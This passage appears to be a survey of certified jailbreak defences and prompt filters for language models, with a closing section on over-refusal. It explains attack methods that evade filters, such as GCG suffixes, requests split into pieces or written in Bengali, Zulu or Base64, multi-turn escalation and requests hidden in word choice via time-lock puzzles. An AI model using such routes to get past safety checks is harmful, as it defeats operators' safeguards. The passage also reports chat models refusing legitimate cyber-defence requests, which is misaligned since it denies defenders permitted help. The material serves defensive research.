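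Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let the smoothing change M characters. The number of changes that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls you get when you draw M balls from an urn containing m balls, m_S of them red:

P(i changes in the suffix) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Summing this from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S gives α, apart from a small correction because one swap in 100 picks the original character again. The vote formula then converts α into the probability that the defence succeeds.

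In the June 2024 version of the SmoothLLM paper, the formula has C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, so it doesn't give a probability. For a four-character prompt with a one-character suffix and three changes, it gives 2.25 instead of 0.75. At the average lengths for Llama 2, the printed terms add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. Robey and colleagues report strong guarantees at those lengths, so they presumably calculated them with the correct term.

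The next table uses the corrected formula for the average Llama 2 attack: 168 characters, a 95-character suffix and 16 swaps.

| k | Safety of one copy (α) | Defence success, 2 copies | Defence success, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 16.7% | 0.1% |

The operator chooses the number of copies and changes, but k depends on the suffix, which the attacker chooses. So a guarantee calculated for k = 5 does not cover a suffix that still works after 11 changes.

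### Attacks that weaken gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks have such a threshold. They built GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests, aimed them at the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and changed more and more characters. The success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off, with no point at which it dropped to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted the curve

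success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

This gives 5.8% after five changes and 2.0% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. The shape makes sense if only a few characters in a suffix matter. Each random change has some chance of hitting one of them, so every further change cuts the chance of having missed them all by the same proportion. Patches are less effective because a single block may miss all the important characters, and their curve levels off at about 4.3%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher.

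Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore relax the assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes in the suffix),

and setting ε to zero brings back the original condition for failure.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants a 95% defence success probability for Llama 2 against GCG, and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. The smoothing changes 24 of the prompt's 240 characters, 100 of which are the suffix. They conclude that ten copies are usually enough.

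Two copies are enough to meet the target. The probability that at least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. One copy therefore narrowly misses the target. With two copies, the defence success probability is at least 1 − 0.071², or 99.5%. Even with k = 8, the value used in one of the paper's plots, two copies give about 97%. An operator who followed the example would generate five times as many answers as the certificate requires.

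A more serious problem is that the example estimates ε from a curve averaged over many suffixes, while the definition applies to a single suffix. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works on one altered copy in 20, or that one suffix in 20 works on every altered copy. In the second case, no number of copies will stop that suffix. Real attacks are probably somewhere in between, and an attacker can test many suffixes and keep the one that works on the most altered copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that operators would need to refit the curve for each model and attack. The result is closer to a forecast for attacks like those already measured than to a guarantee against new ones.

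### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoid assumptions about how attacks break. Their procedure, erase-and-check, can wrap around any prompt filter. Against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
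3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

The proof supposes that an attacker adds a suffix of up to d tokens to a harmful request that the filter flags. One of the versions the procedure checks has exactly those tokens erased, so it is the original request. The filter flags that version and the procedure blocks the prompt, regardless of what the added tokens are or how the attacker found them.

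The filter blocks a prompt if it flags any version of it, whereas SmoothLLM uses a majority vote. Blocking on a single flag makes the proof possible, but it gives no guarantee for harmless prompts, which the filter may flag by mistake. Kumar and colleagues consider a guarantee for harmful prompts alone sufficient because users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful.

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so measuring it doesn't require any attacks. With Llama 2 prompted to act as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The procedure passed 97% of safe prompts when set to guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, as a filter. It flagged all 120 AdvBench requests in its test set, and the procedure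 passed 98% of safe prompts with this filter. Its training data also came from AdvBench, so the perfect detection score may not carry over to requests written in other styles.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table gives the count for a 100-token prompt. The last column shows how often the procedure would block a harmless prompt if each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

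| Added tokens covered | Checks | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Up to three, scattered anywhere | 166,751 | almost 100% |

The number in the last row is so large because any one, two or three of the 100 tokens might be the added ones, and the procedure has to try every combination.

In practice the errors are far from independent, because the versions of a prompt are nearly identical and the filter tends to treat them alike. With DistilBERT and blocks of up to 30 tokens, the procedure wrongly blocked only two of 120 safe prompts (1.7%). It also helped that Kumar and colleagues had included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training examples. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as the number of checks grew.

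The computation can't be avoided in the same way. For scattered tokens, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt when the procedure erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. The test prompts must have been much shorter than 100 tokens, because erasing up to six scattered tokens from a prompt of that length would require about 1.27 billion checks.

With a small classifier as the filter, covering 20-token suffixes takes 21 forward passes, while the main model needs about 300 to generate a 300-token answer. The certificate therefore takes much less compute than the answer it protects. The procedure ran up to 20 times slower with Llama 2 as the filter than with DistilBERT.

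### Faster versions without a proof

Kumar and colleagues also offer three shortcuts without the certificate. They tested these with suffixes that they had used GCG to tune directly against the DistilBERT filter. Without any erasing, 20-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past the filter.

RandEC checks a random selection of the shortened prompts. Checking 30% of them, or about six for a 20-token limit, detected more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. If the filter flagged only the exact original request, RandEC would have caught about 30% of the attacks with the longest suffixes. So removing part of a suffix must often be enough for the filter to flag the prompt.

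GreedyEC repeatedly erases whichever token's removal most increases the filter's harm score. After nine rounds it caught over 94% of attacks, took under 0.06 seconds and flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. On a 100-token prompt, nine rounds take about 865 checks. This is far more than the certified procedure needs for suffixes, but GreedyEC works without knowing where the attacker put the tokens. GradEC searches for the tokens to erase by calculating how each one affects the filter's output. It did worse, catching 76% of attacks after 100 rounds.

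All these suffixes targeted the filter without RandEC. An attacker who knew about RandEC could look for suffixes that still work after losing some of their tokens, and no proof rules them out.

### Hiding part of the prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the chatbot itself. Its method, stratified ablation, hides a random part of the user's text from the model but leaves the operator's instructions and the chat formatting intact. The visible tokens keep their original positions, which confuses the model less than deleting the hidden tokens would. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, Llama 3 8B, to recognise harmful intent from partial prompts, so an operator can't add this safeguard without changing the weights.

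With 70% of the user's tokens visible, the method cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. At that setting, the model scored 67.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 68.3% when 90% of the tokens were visible.

The certificate is much less convincing than these measurements. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all the tokens the attacker changed. Such a copy looks the same as one made from the original prompt. The proof shows that the majority verdict survives if its lead over the alternative is greater than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires only a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, a far weaker condition.

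The difference determines whether there is any guarantee. With 70% of tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden 30% of the time, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4. Because a lead can't exceed 1, the method certifies no changed tokens at this setting. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 14.6 changed tokens for GCG, which even their weaker condition couldn't give. With their 100,000 samples, the largest lead they could establish at their chosen confidence level is about 0.99986, enough to certify seven changed tokens.

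Certifying the defence against even one changed token requires hiding more than half of the user's text. With 90% hidden, the condition in the proof allows up to six changed tokens, but the MMLU score drops to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The full set of certification runs took about 450 hours of processor time on high-end Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

### Text and images together

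Some inputs are harmful only in combination, such as a harmless caption and a harmless photograph that together make a hateful joke. Certifying the text and the image separately doesn't help, because an attacker could stay within both certified limits and still change the verdict on the pair.

Delattre and colleagues certify the image and text together. They add Gaussian noise to the image, randomly replace a quarter of the tokens in the part of the text where an attacker may append something, and run a safety filter on 10,000 noisy versions. The image noise also makes the guarantee easier to calculate. With text alone, many noisy versions have the same likelihood ratio between the attacked and original inputs, so the worst-case calculation has to split groups of tied versions. Continuous noise breaks the ties and leaves a single equation to solve.

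Delattre and colleagues tested the method on memes that the filter flagged only when it saw text and image together. Among the 100 examples for which at least one method certified anything, the average certificate covered about three appended tokens. Against an attacker who replaces existing tokens, the average was 0.33 tokens with the combined method and 1.02 with text smoothing alone. They point out that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a larger certificate may be impossible for this kind of attack. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on an H100. A faster version took 44 seconds but covered smaller changes.

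The filter is also very strict. It flags an input if more than 0.0046% of the noisy versions look unsafe, so one unsafe verdict in 10,000 is enough. If noise alone makes the filter misread a harmless input that often, the filter will block it. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing lowers the filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Erase-and-check covers 20 appended tokens with 21 checks, while this smoothing method covers three with 10,000. Erase-and-check needs fewer because erasing can undo an addition exactly, so one check of the right version is sufficient. Smoothing's guarantee depends on showing that enough of its random versions would still look unsafe after the worst possible attack. Smoothing also covers changes to the image and replaced words, which erase-and-check can't undo.

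### Cheaper certificates with a weaker promise

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by replacing the full certificate with a quick test called a proxy certificate. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier, and approves the result if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 sample inputs and choose a value at which the proxy rarely approves inputs that the full certificate rejects. They also correct for changes an attacker might make later.

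For photographs, the proxy reduced the certification step from 1,950 runs to one. The system still used 50 runs to choose the label, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. At a distance of 0.14, 56% of photographs passed the proxy test, compared with 70% for the full certificate. At 0.5, the figures were 29% and 55%. An operator can also use the proxy first and run the full certificate only on inputs that fail it. With this combination, 72% passed at 0.14, but it took 829 runs on average.

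A full certificate means that, with high confidence, no change within the limit can flip the label of a particular input. The proxy instead guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both have their labels flipped by an attacker and be wrongly approved. This assumes that the inputs, before any tampering, resemble the sample used to set the threshold.

That is a poor fit for jailbreaks, because the attacker chooses the harmful request as well as the disguise. If attacks make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, the proxy could approve all of them and stay well within its 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control the mix of inputs, and suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where a low error rate is tolerable.

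They present the method as suitable for language models, but their only text experiment sorts news articles into four topics. It uses RoBERTa, a model that processes text but doesn't hold conversations, and includes no jailbreaks. The table shows the share of articles that each method certified.

| Inserted tokens | Full certificate | Proxy | Proxy's measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
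| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The proxy covers only inserted tokens, while the full certificate also covers deleted and replaced ones. The risk column seems to give the share of all articles that the proxy approved without the full certificate's support. If so, nearly three quarters of the proxy's approvals at five inserted tokens lacked that support. The 5% limit holds in every row, but it applies to all articles, so most approvals can be unsupported when the proxy approves very few.

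### Attacks outside every limit

All these certificates for text hold only if the attacker adds or changes no more than a set number of characters or tokens. Someone who rewords a request may change nearly all of them while keeping the meaning. PAIR does this automatically, and none of these certificates covers such rewording.

Even small rewordings can escape erase-and-check. The guarantee holds only if the prompt contains the original request word for word, so that erasing can recover it. If the attacker replaces one word with a synonym, erasing cannot restore the original. The filter may still recognise the new wording, but this is not guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself to future work.

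An attacker can also keep the request intact and place it inside a long story. Covering a 200-token addition at the end would take only 201 checks, but a story has text before and after the request. For a 100-token prompt, covering even two inserted blocks of up to 20 tokens each takes more than a million checks.

The certificates also don't cover harmful requests that the safeguard fails to recognise in their plain form. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check had no guarantee for the 8% of AdvBench requests that the filter missed, and an attacker could submit those unchanged. SmoothLLM has the same gap if the model already answers a harmful request, since changing a few letters adds nothing that would prompt a refusal.

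## How do prompt filters decide what to block?

Erase-and-check is limited by the quality of the prompt filter inside it, and a filter can also work alone. Almost every filter scores the prompt and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Some scores measure how odd the text looks, which takes little compute. Others measure what the user seems to want, and a second language model may write several hundred tokens of reasoning to produce such a score.

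### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a prompt of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as

perplexity = exp[−(1/t) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_t)],

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Suppose the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If a scrap of gibberish with a probability of 1/10,000 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to about 28.

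The filter needs one pass of a small model over the prompt. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it may need no extra computation, because the main model already calculates the probabilities the filter uses as it runs.

GCG's suffixes stand out on this measure. Alon and Kamfonas scored more than 1,400 GCG prompts with GPT-2, an early language model, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. To set the threshold, they looked for the value that gave the best F2 score on a mix of attacks and ordinary prompts. F2 belongs to a family of measures,

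F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags. Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight, so a missed attack counts for more than a false alarm. The best threshold was 997.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used a simpler rule, setting the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt. But under this rule, a single request with unusually high perplexity in the reference collection raises the threshold for every prompt. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule with a different collection and scoring model, 62% of GCG prompts aimed at Llama 3 got through.

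Ordinary text can also score high. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity rises from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd", so one typo is enough to cross Alon and Kamfonas's threshold. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for short phrases, code, mathematics and languages other than English. Because GCG prompts are longer than many of these harmless high-scoring texts, they trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set and none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

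An attacker can try to make the suffix more fluent. Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to GCG's objective, and nearly all the resulting prompts passed the basic filter. A windowed filter, which scores ten-token chunks so that readable text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't hide a stretch of gibberish, still stopped most of them. The attacker's best compromise was a ten-token suffix, which worked on the model 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time.

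Most attackers don't need that compromise, because a persuasive story or role-play is already fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 readable jailbreaks at five thresholds, and the filter never flagged one. Such tests can also be noisy. The attack success rate on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was 24% without a defence and 11% with the filter, although the filter had blocked nothing.

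### Small classifiers trained on attacks

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what attacks look like. Meta's Prompt Guard, one such classifier, has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a small chatbot. The original version scored a prompt in a single pass for two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe Prompt Guard 2, which detects only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions. Meta narrowed the filter's scope because the first version, which also checked for subtler manipulation, raised too many false alarms when it had no information about the user's goal.

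The comparison used the threshold that 1% of harmless prompts exceed. An operator can find this threshold by scoring 10,000 harmless prompts and taking the hundredth-highest score. At this threshold, the original version caught 21.2% of English attacks and the new version caught 97.5%. A smaller version, with 22 million parameters, caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds for a 512-token prompt instead of 92.

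This improvement does not show up in the AUC, a common summary statistic that measures the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.987 for the original and 0.980 for the new version. A filter can rank prompts well overall and still miss most attacks at the only thresholds an operator would accept.

Prompt Guard detects jailbreak techniques, whether or not the subject is harmful. It may therefore let through a harmful request that is stated bluntly, leaving the main model to refuse it.

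### Guard models that judge the request

Guard models classify prompts by their content. *Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer classifier, credits Meta's Llama Guard with pioneering this approach in 2023. Meta built Llama Guard by training Llama 2-7B further on labelled safety examples. Its input is a written policy with six categories of harm, followed by the prompt. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and adds the category if the prompt is unsafe. An operator who runs the model can also use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold for it, instead of accepting the more likely word.

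Llama Guard's training ties it to particular categories, although in principle an operator could change what it blocks by editing the policy. *TRACE* (2026) lists all four generations of Llama Guard as unable to take custom categories. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard, the YuFeng-XGuard models and a guard built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS can take them.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, also uses a fixed definition of harm. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A prompt filter uses only the first label.

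Newer guards can be as accurate as much larger, older ones. The usual measure is F1, the formula above with β set to 1, which weights precision and recall equally. On seven sets of prompts, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.9 for its own 0.8-billion-parameter prompt filter and 85.8 for WildGuard.

A later version isn't always better. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 68.8 on harmful requests for Llama Guard 3 and 65.5 for Llama Guard 4, which is 50% larger. WildGuard scored 77.8. Differences in policy probably explain part of these gaps, since a guard trained on one list of harms scores lower when the test uses another.

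An operator can also ask a general chatbot whether a prompt is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 safety filters, including general models used this way. The best specialised filters caught 93–96% of undisguised harmful content, matching the best general models. Specialised filters were also typically about five times faster. General models did better on three of four sets of jailbreaks, but the leading commercial ones cost 10 to 100 times as much per check.

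### Filters that reason before deciding

A jailbreak often hides its purpose, so some filters identify what the user is asking for before they choose a label. One version of SelfDefend uses a model to judge directly whether a prompt is harmful, and another first summarises the user's intention. Wang and colleagues tested both on DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. The direct version let through 59% of these attacks, compared with 13% for the summary version. On handwritten jailbreaks, the summary made almost no difference.

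GuardReasoner writes out its full reasoning before giving a label. The table shows the share of attack prompts that passed each filter when Wang and colleagues used it to protect Llama 3-8B. They tested the original versions of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 62% | 8% | 39% | 2% | 0% |
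| Handwritten jailbreaks | 100% | 0% | 56% | 3% | 1% |
| Persuasive prompts written by a model (TAP) | 100% | 94% | 46% | 6% | 7% |
| Request split into pieces (DrAttack) | 100% | 94% | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| Request in Bengali | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| Harm spread over several messages (ActorAttack) | 100% | over 99% | 97% | 76% | 74% |

Reasoning helps most with split requests and requests in Bengali, where the meaning is hardest to see. It barely helps when the harm is spread over several messages.

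Written reasoning is also slow. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner took 792 milliseconds per check and scored 81.0 on harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard, a 2025 guard from Alibaba that is half GuardReasoner's size and writes no reasoning, scored 83.7 in 54 milliseconds. Good training can therefore replace written reasoning on standard tests, but those tests contain fewer disguised requests than the table above.

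ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard give the label first and explain it only on request. This saves time, but an explanation written after the decision can't improve the decision. Liu and colleagues' system, REALGUARD, reasons without words by feeding the model's internal state back into the model before it gives a label. It scored 82.8 in 57 milliseconds. The 8-billion-parameter version used fewer than two of these steps on average. It also started from GuardReasoner's trained weights, so the extra training may account for much of the gain.

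### What one check costs

The computation needed to read or write one token is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. The next table applies this rule to a 60-token prompt and a 300-token answer from a main model with 70 billion parameters. It leaves out the guard's policy and other fixed instructions, which the operator can process once and reuse. The counts of written tokens for the last three filters come from Liu and colleagues, whose tests required labels for answers as well as prompts.

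| Filter | What it outputs | Tokens written | Computation, as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with the smallest GPT-2 | A number | 0 | 0.03% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million) | Attack score | 0 | 0.02% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | "Safe" or "unsafe", and a category | 3 | 2% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | Three labels | 21 | 2% |
| GuardReasoner (8 billion) | Reasoning, then three labels | 285 | 11% |

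With an 8-billion-parameter main model, GuardReasoner would use 96% as much computation as the answer itself.

A filter that runs before the main model saves compute overall if the fraction of prompts it blocks is larger than the ratio of its compute per prompt to the main model's. To break even, Prompt Guard 2 would have to block about one prompt in 5,000, Llama Guard 3 one in 50, and GuardReasoner one in nine. The real savings are smaller, because the main model would have answered many of the blocked prompts with a short refusal.

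The operator can also run the filter and the main model at the same time, as SelfDefend does. The service holds back the first words of the answer until the filter finishes. If the filter passes the prompt, the user waits hardly any longer than usual. If it blocks the prompt, the service stops the main model. At 60 tokens a second, the main model would have written about two tokens by the time Llama Guard 3 finished and 48 by the time GuardReasoner did, so even with the slower filter, the service would avoid generating most of a 300-token answer. Wang and colleagues found that most prompt filters added a negligible delay and that some shortened the average response.

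### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless requests. The figures below are invented, for 10,000 prompts of which 100 are attacks.

| Block if the score is above | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 15 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| 0.2 | 5 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more attacks and blocks 89 more harmless requests, or about four for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops ten more attacks but blocks about 40 more harmless requests for each one. An operator willing to block ten harmless requests to stop one attack should choose 0.5. A service that handles more dangerous subjects might reasonably choose 0.2.

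A filter's setting can matter as much as the choice of filter. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline cases. Strict mode, which *PGuard* (2026) used for its comparisons, treats these cases as unsafe, while loose mode treats them as safe. Liu and colleagues found that switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raised its F1 on requests from 76.5 to 83.7 but lowered its F1 on answers from 81.3 to 79.1. An operator may therefore want different settings for requests and answers.

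### What a prompt cannot reveal

A locksmith, a worried homeowner and a burglar might all ask how burglars open a certain lock. If they use the same words, a filter that sees only the prompt has to treat them alike. A larger model or more training can't fix this, though information about the account or the service might help. Waibl and colleagues left borderline requests out of their tests, so the 93–96% detection rates are weak evidence of how well filters handle cases like this.

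A prompt filter also checks only the prompt, not the main model's answer. Prompt Guard let through all 315 of the Bengali requests, but Llama 3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of them even without a filter. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that harmful requests got past Llama Guard when they were in Zulu, in a simple cipher or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Such requests are dangerous only if the main model can interpret them.

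Harm spread over several messages is even harder to detect. Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests into four steps and got harmful answers in an average of 42% of conversations across six models. Four of those models had refused all 100 single-message attacks.

Showing the filter the whole conversation didn't solve the problem. Pratap and colleagues added a monitor that keeps a running total,

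new total = max(0, old total + ℓ),

where ℓ is positive if the latest evidence looks more like an attack than an ordinary chat, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. It caught only 12% of the successful attacks, because steps that look harmless never push the total up. Four turns also give a running total little time to build, so the test is hard on this kind of monitor. Pratap and colleagues chose the rule themselves, because the published design they were testing didn't specify one.

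### A proof that some prompts defeat every fast filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast prompt filter can work. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. To solve it, someone must find the remainder when

r^(2^t)

is divided by n, a product of two secret prime numbers. The proof assumes that there is no faster way than squaring r over and over, t times, and that extra processors don't help.

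The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 35, r = 2 and t = 5, the solver squares five times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35, and gets 4, 16, 11, 16 and finally 11. The maker knows that 35 is 5 × 7, so they can divide the exponent, 32, by 4 × 6 and use the remainder, 8, instead. Since 2⁸ is 256, the remainder after division by 35 is again 11. When t is in the billions, the shortcut saves almost all the work.

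The attack uses the puzzle to hide a request:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the solution to a new puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker runs a simple program that writes innocent prompts. Such a program normally picks each word with the help of random numbers, and the attacker supplies the digits from step 1 instead.
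3. The filter receives a prompt that looks exactly like the program's other output. It doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the hidden request.
4. The main model works out the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which researchers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the main model and lacks full access to its internals, and that there is a large variety of innocent prompts. Above all, it assumes that someone built the main model to carry out step 4. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

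In a stronger version of the theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the filter fails even if it has far more computing time than the model, as long as it can't break standard encryption. Another theorem covers output filters, but it relies on a specially constructed definition of harm as well as a specially constructed model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems support this only in the sense that no external filter is guaranteed to work on every possible model. They don't show that any model now in use can be attacked with a message hidden in the choice of words, and they give no error rate for filters such as Llama Guard or Prompt Guard. An ordinary model wouldn't look for such a message unless the prompt told it to, and a filter could flag that instruction.

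The proof does identify a real weakness, which is that the main model can interpret some requests that a filter using less compute can't. The Zulu and Base64 attacks exploit this in a much simpler way. A more capable filter narrows the gap but needs more compute. A guard can instead read the main model's internal signals, as *PGuard* does. By the time the model has decoded a hidden request, its internal state may show what the request is, and the theorem about fast external filters doesn't rule out detecting it there.

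## How much useful content do filters block?

Harmful requests make up so little of ordinary traffic that even an accurate prompt filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95 of the harmful ones. The table shows the results at different false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
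|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

The last column is the filter's precision. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false positive rate, then

precision = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

On traffic like this, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. At a 1% false positive rate, catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Meta compared its versions of Prompt Guard at a 1% false positive rate, which is convenient for comparison, but at that rate 99 of every 100 requests blocked on this traffic would be harmless.

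Precision also depends on the share of traffic that is harmful, so an operator can't assume that a figure from one service applies to another. An alarm from the filter in the first row multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 95, which is the filter's detection rate (0.95) divided by its false-positive rate (0.01). In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and end at about 1 to 105. On a service where one request in 100 is harmful, they would start at 1 to 99 and end close to even.

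False alarms also fall unevenly on users. A filter for biological weapons will rarely block a cake recipe, but it may well block a question about vaccines. Suppose 1% of the million requests concern biology and all 500 false alarms in the third row fall on them. The service's false positive rate is still 0.05%, but the filter wrongly blocks 5% of biology requests. A biologist who sends 20 such requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once a day.

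### How researchers test for over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls these "seemingly toxic" prompts and gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a Python program.

Most of the prompts come from two collections, XSTest and OR-Bench. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including prompts that use figures of speech or words with double meanings, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Justin Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench with language models. One model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and other models removed any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 that were difficult even for leading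 models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of a training method, uses 962 manually filtered prompts from OR-Bench and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. Another language model labels each answer as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count toward the refusal rate. The final score is the average of the two collections' refusal rates, so each XSTest prompt has about four and a half times the weight of an OR-Bench prompt.

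The labels rest on the assumption that a prompt is harmless whoever sends it. That assumption is safe for the Python question but less safe for many OR-Bench prompts, which began as harmful requests and were judged harmless mostly by other models. If a few of them are risky, a system that correctly blocks them is marked wrong.

False positive rates are much higher on these tests than in ordinary use, because the test prompts are all hard cases. Suppose a filter blocks 30% of borderline prompts and 0.01% of all other harmless ones. Its overall false positive rate is 0.04% if one harmless request in 1,000 is borderline, and 0.61% if one in 50 is. An operator can't convert a test score into a rate for a real service without knowing how common borderline requests are there.

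Such tests are more useful for comparing two versions of the same system, but the choice of prompts can still distort the result. If the prompts are ones that existing models tend to refuse, those models will look bad, and a new model that makes different mistakes will look better than it is.

### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Real requests from people doing legitimate work avoid some of these problems. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post from the research group Scale Labs, analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore came from a defender.

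The chat models themselves refused 12.2% of the requests outright, and the rate varied greatly with the task. The study did not measure separate filters, which might do better or worse.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

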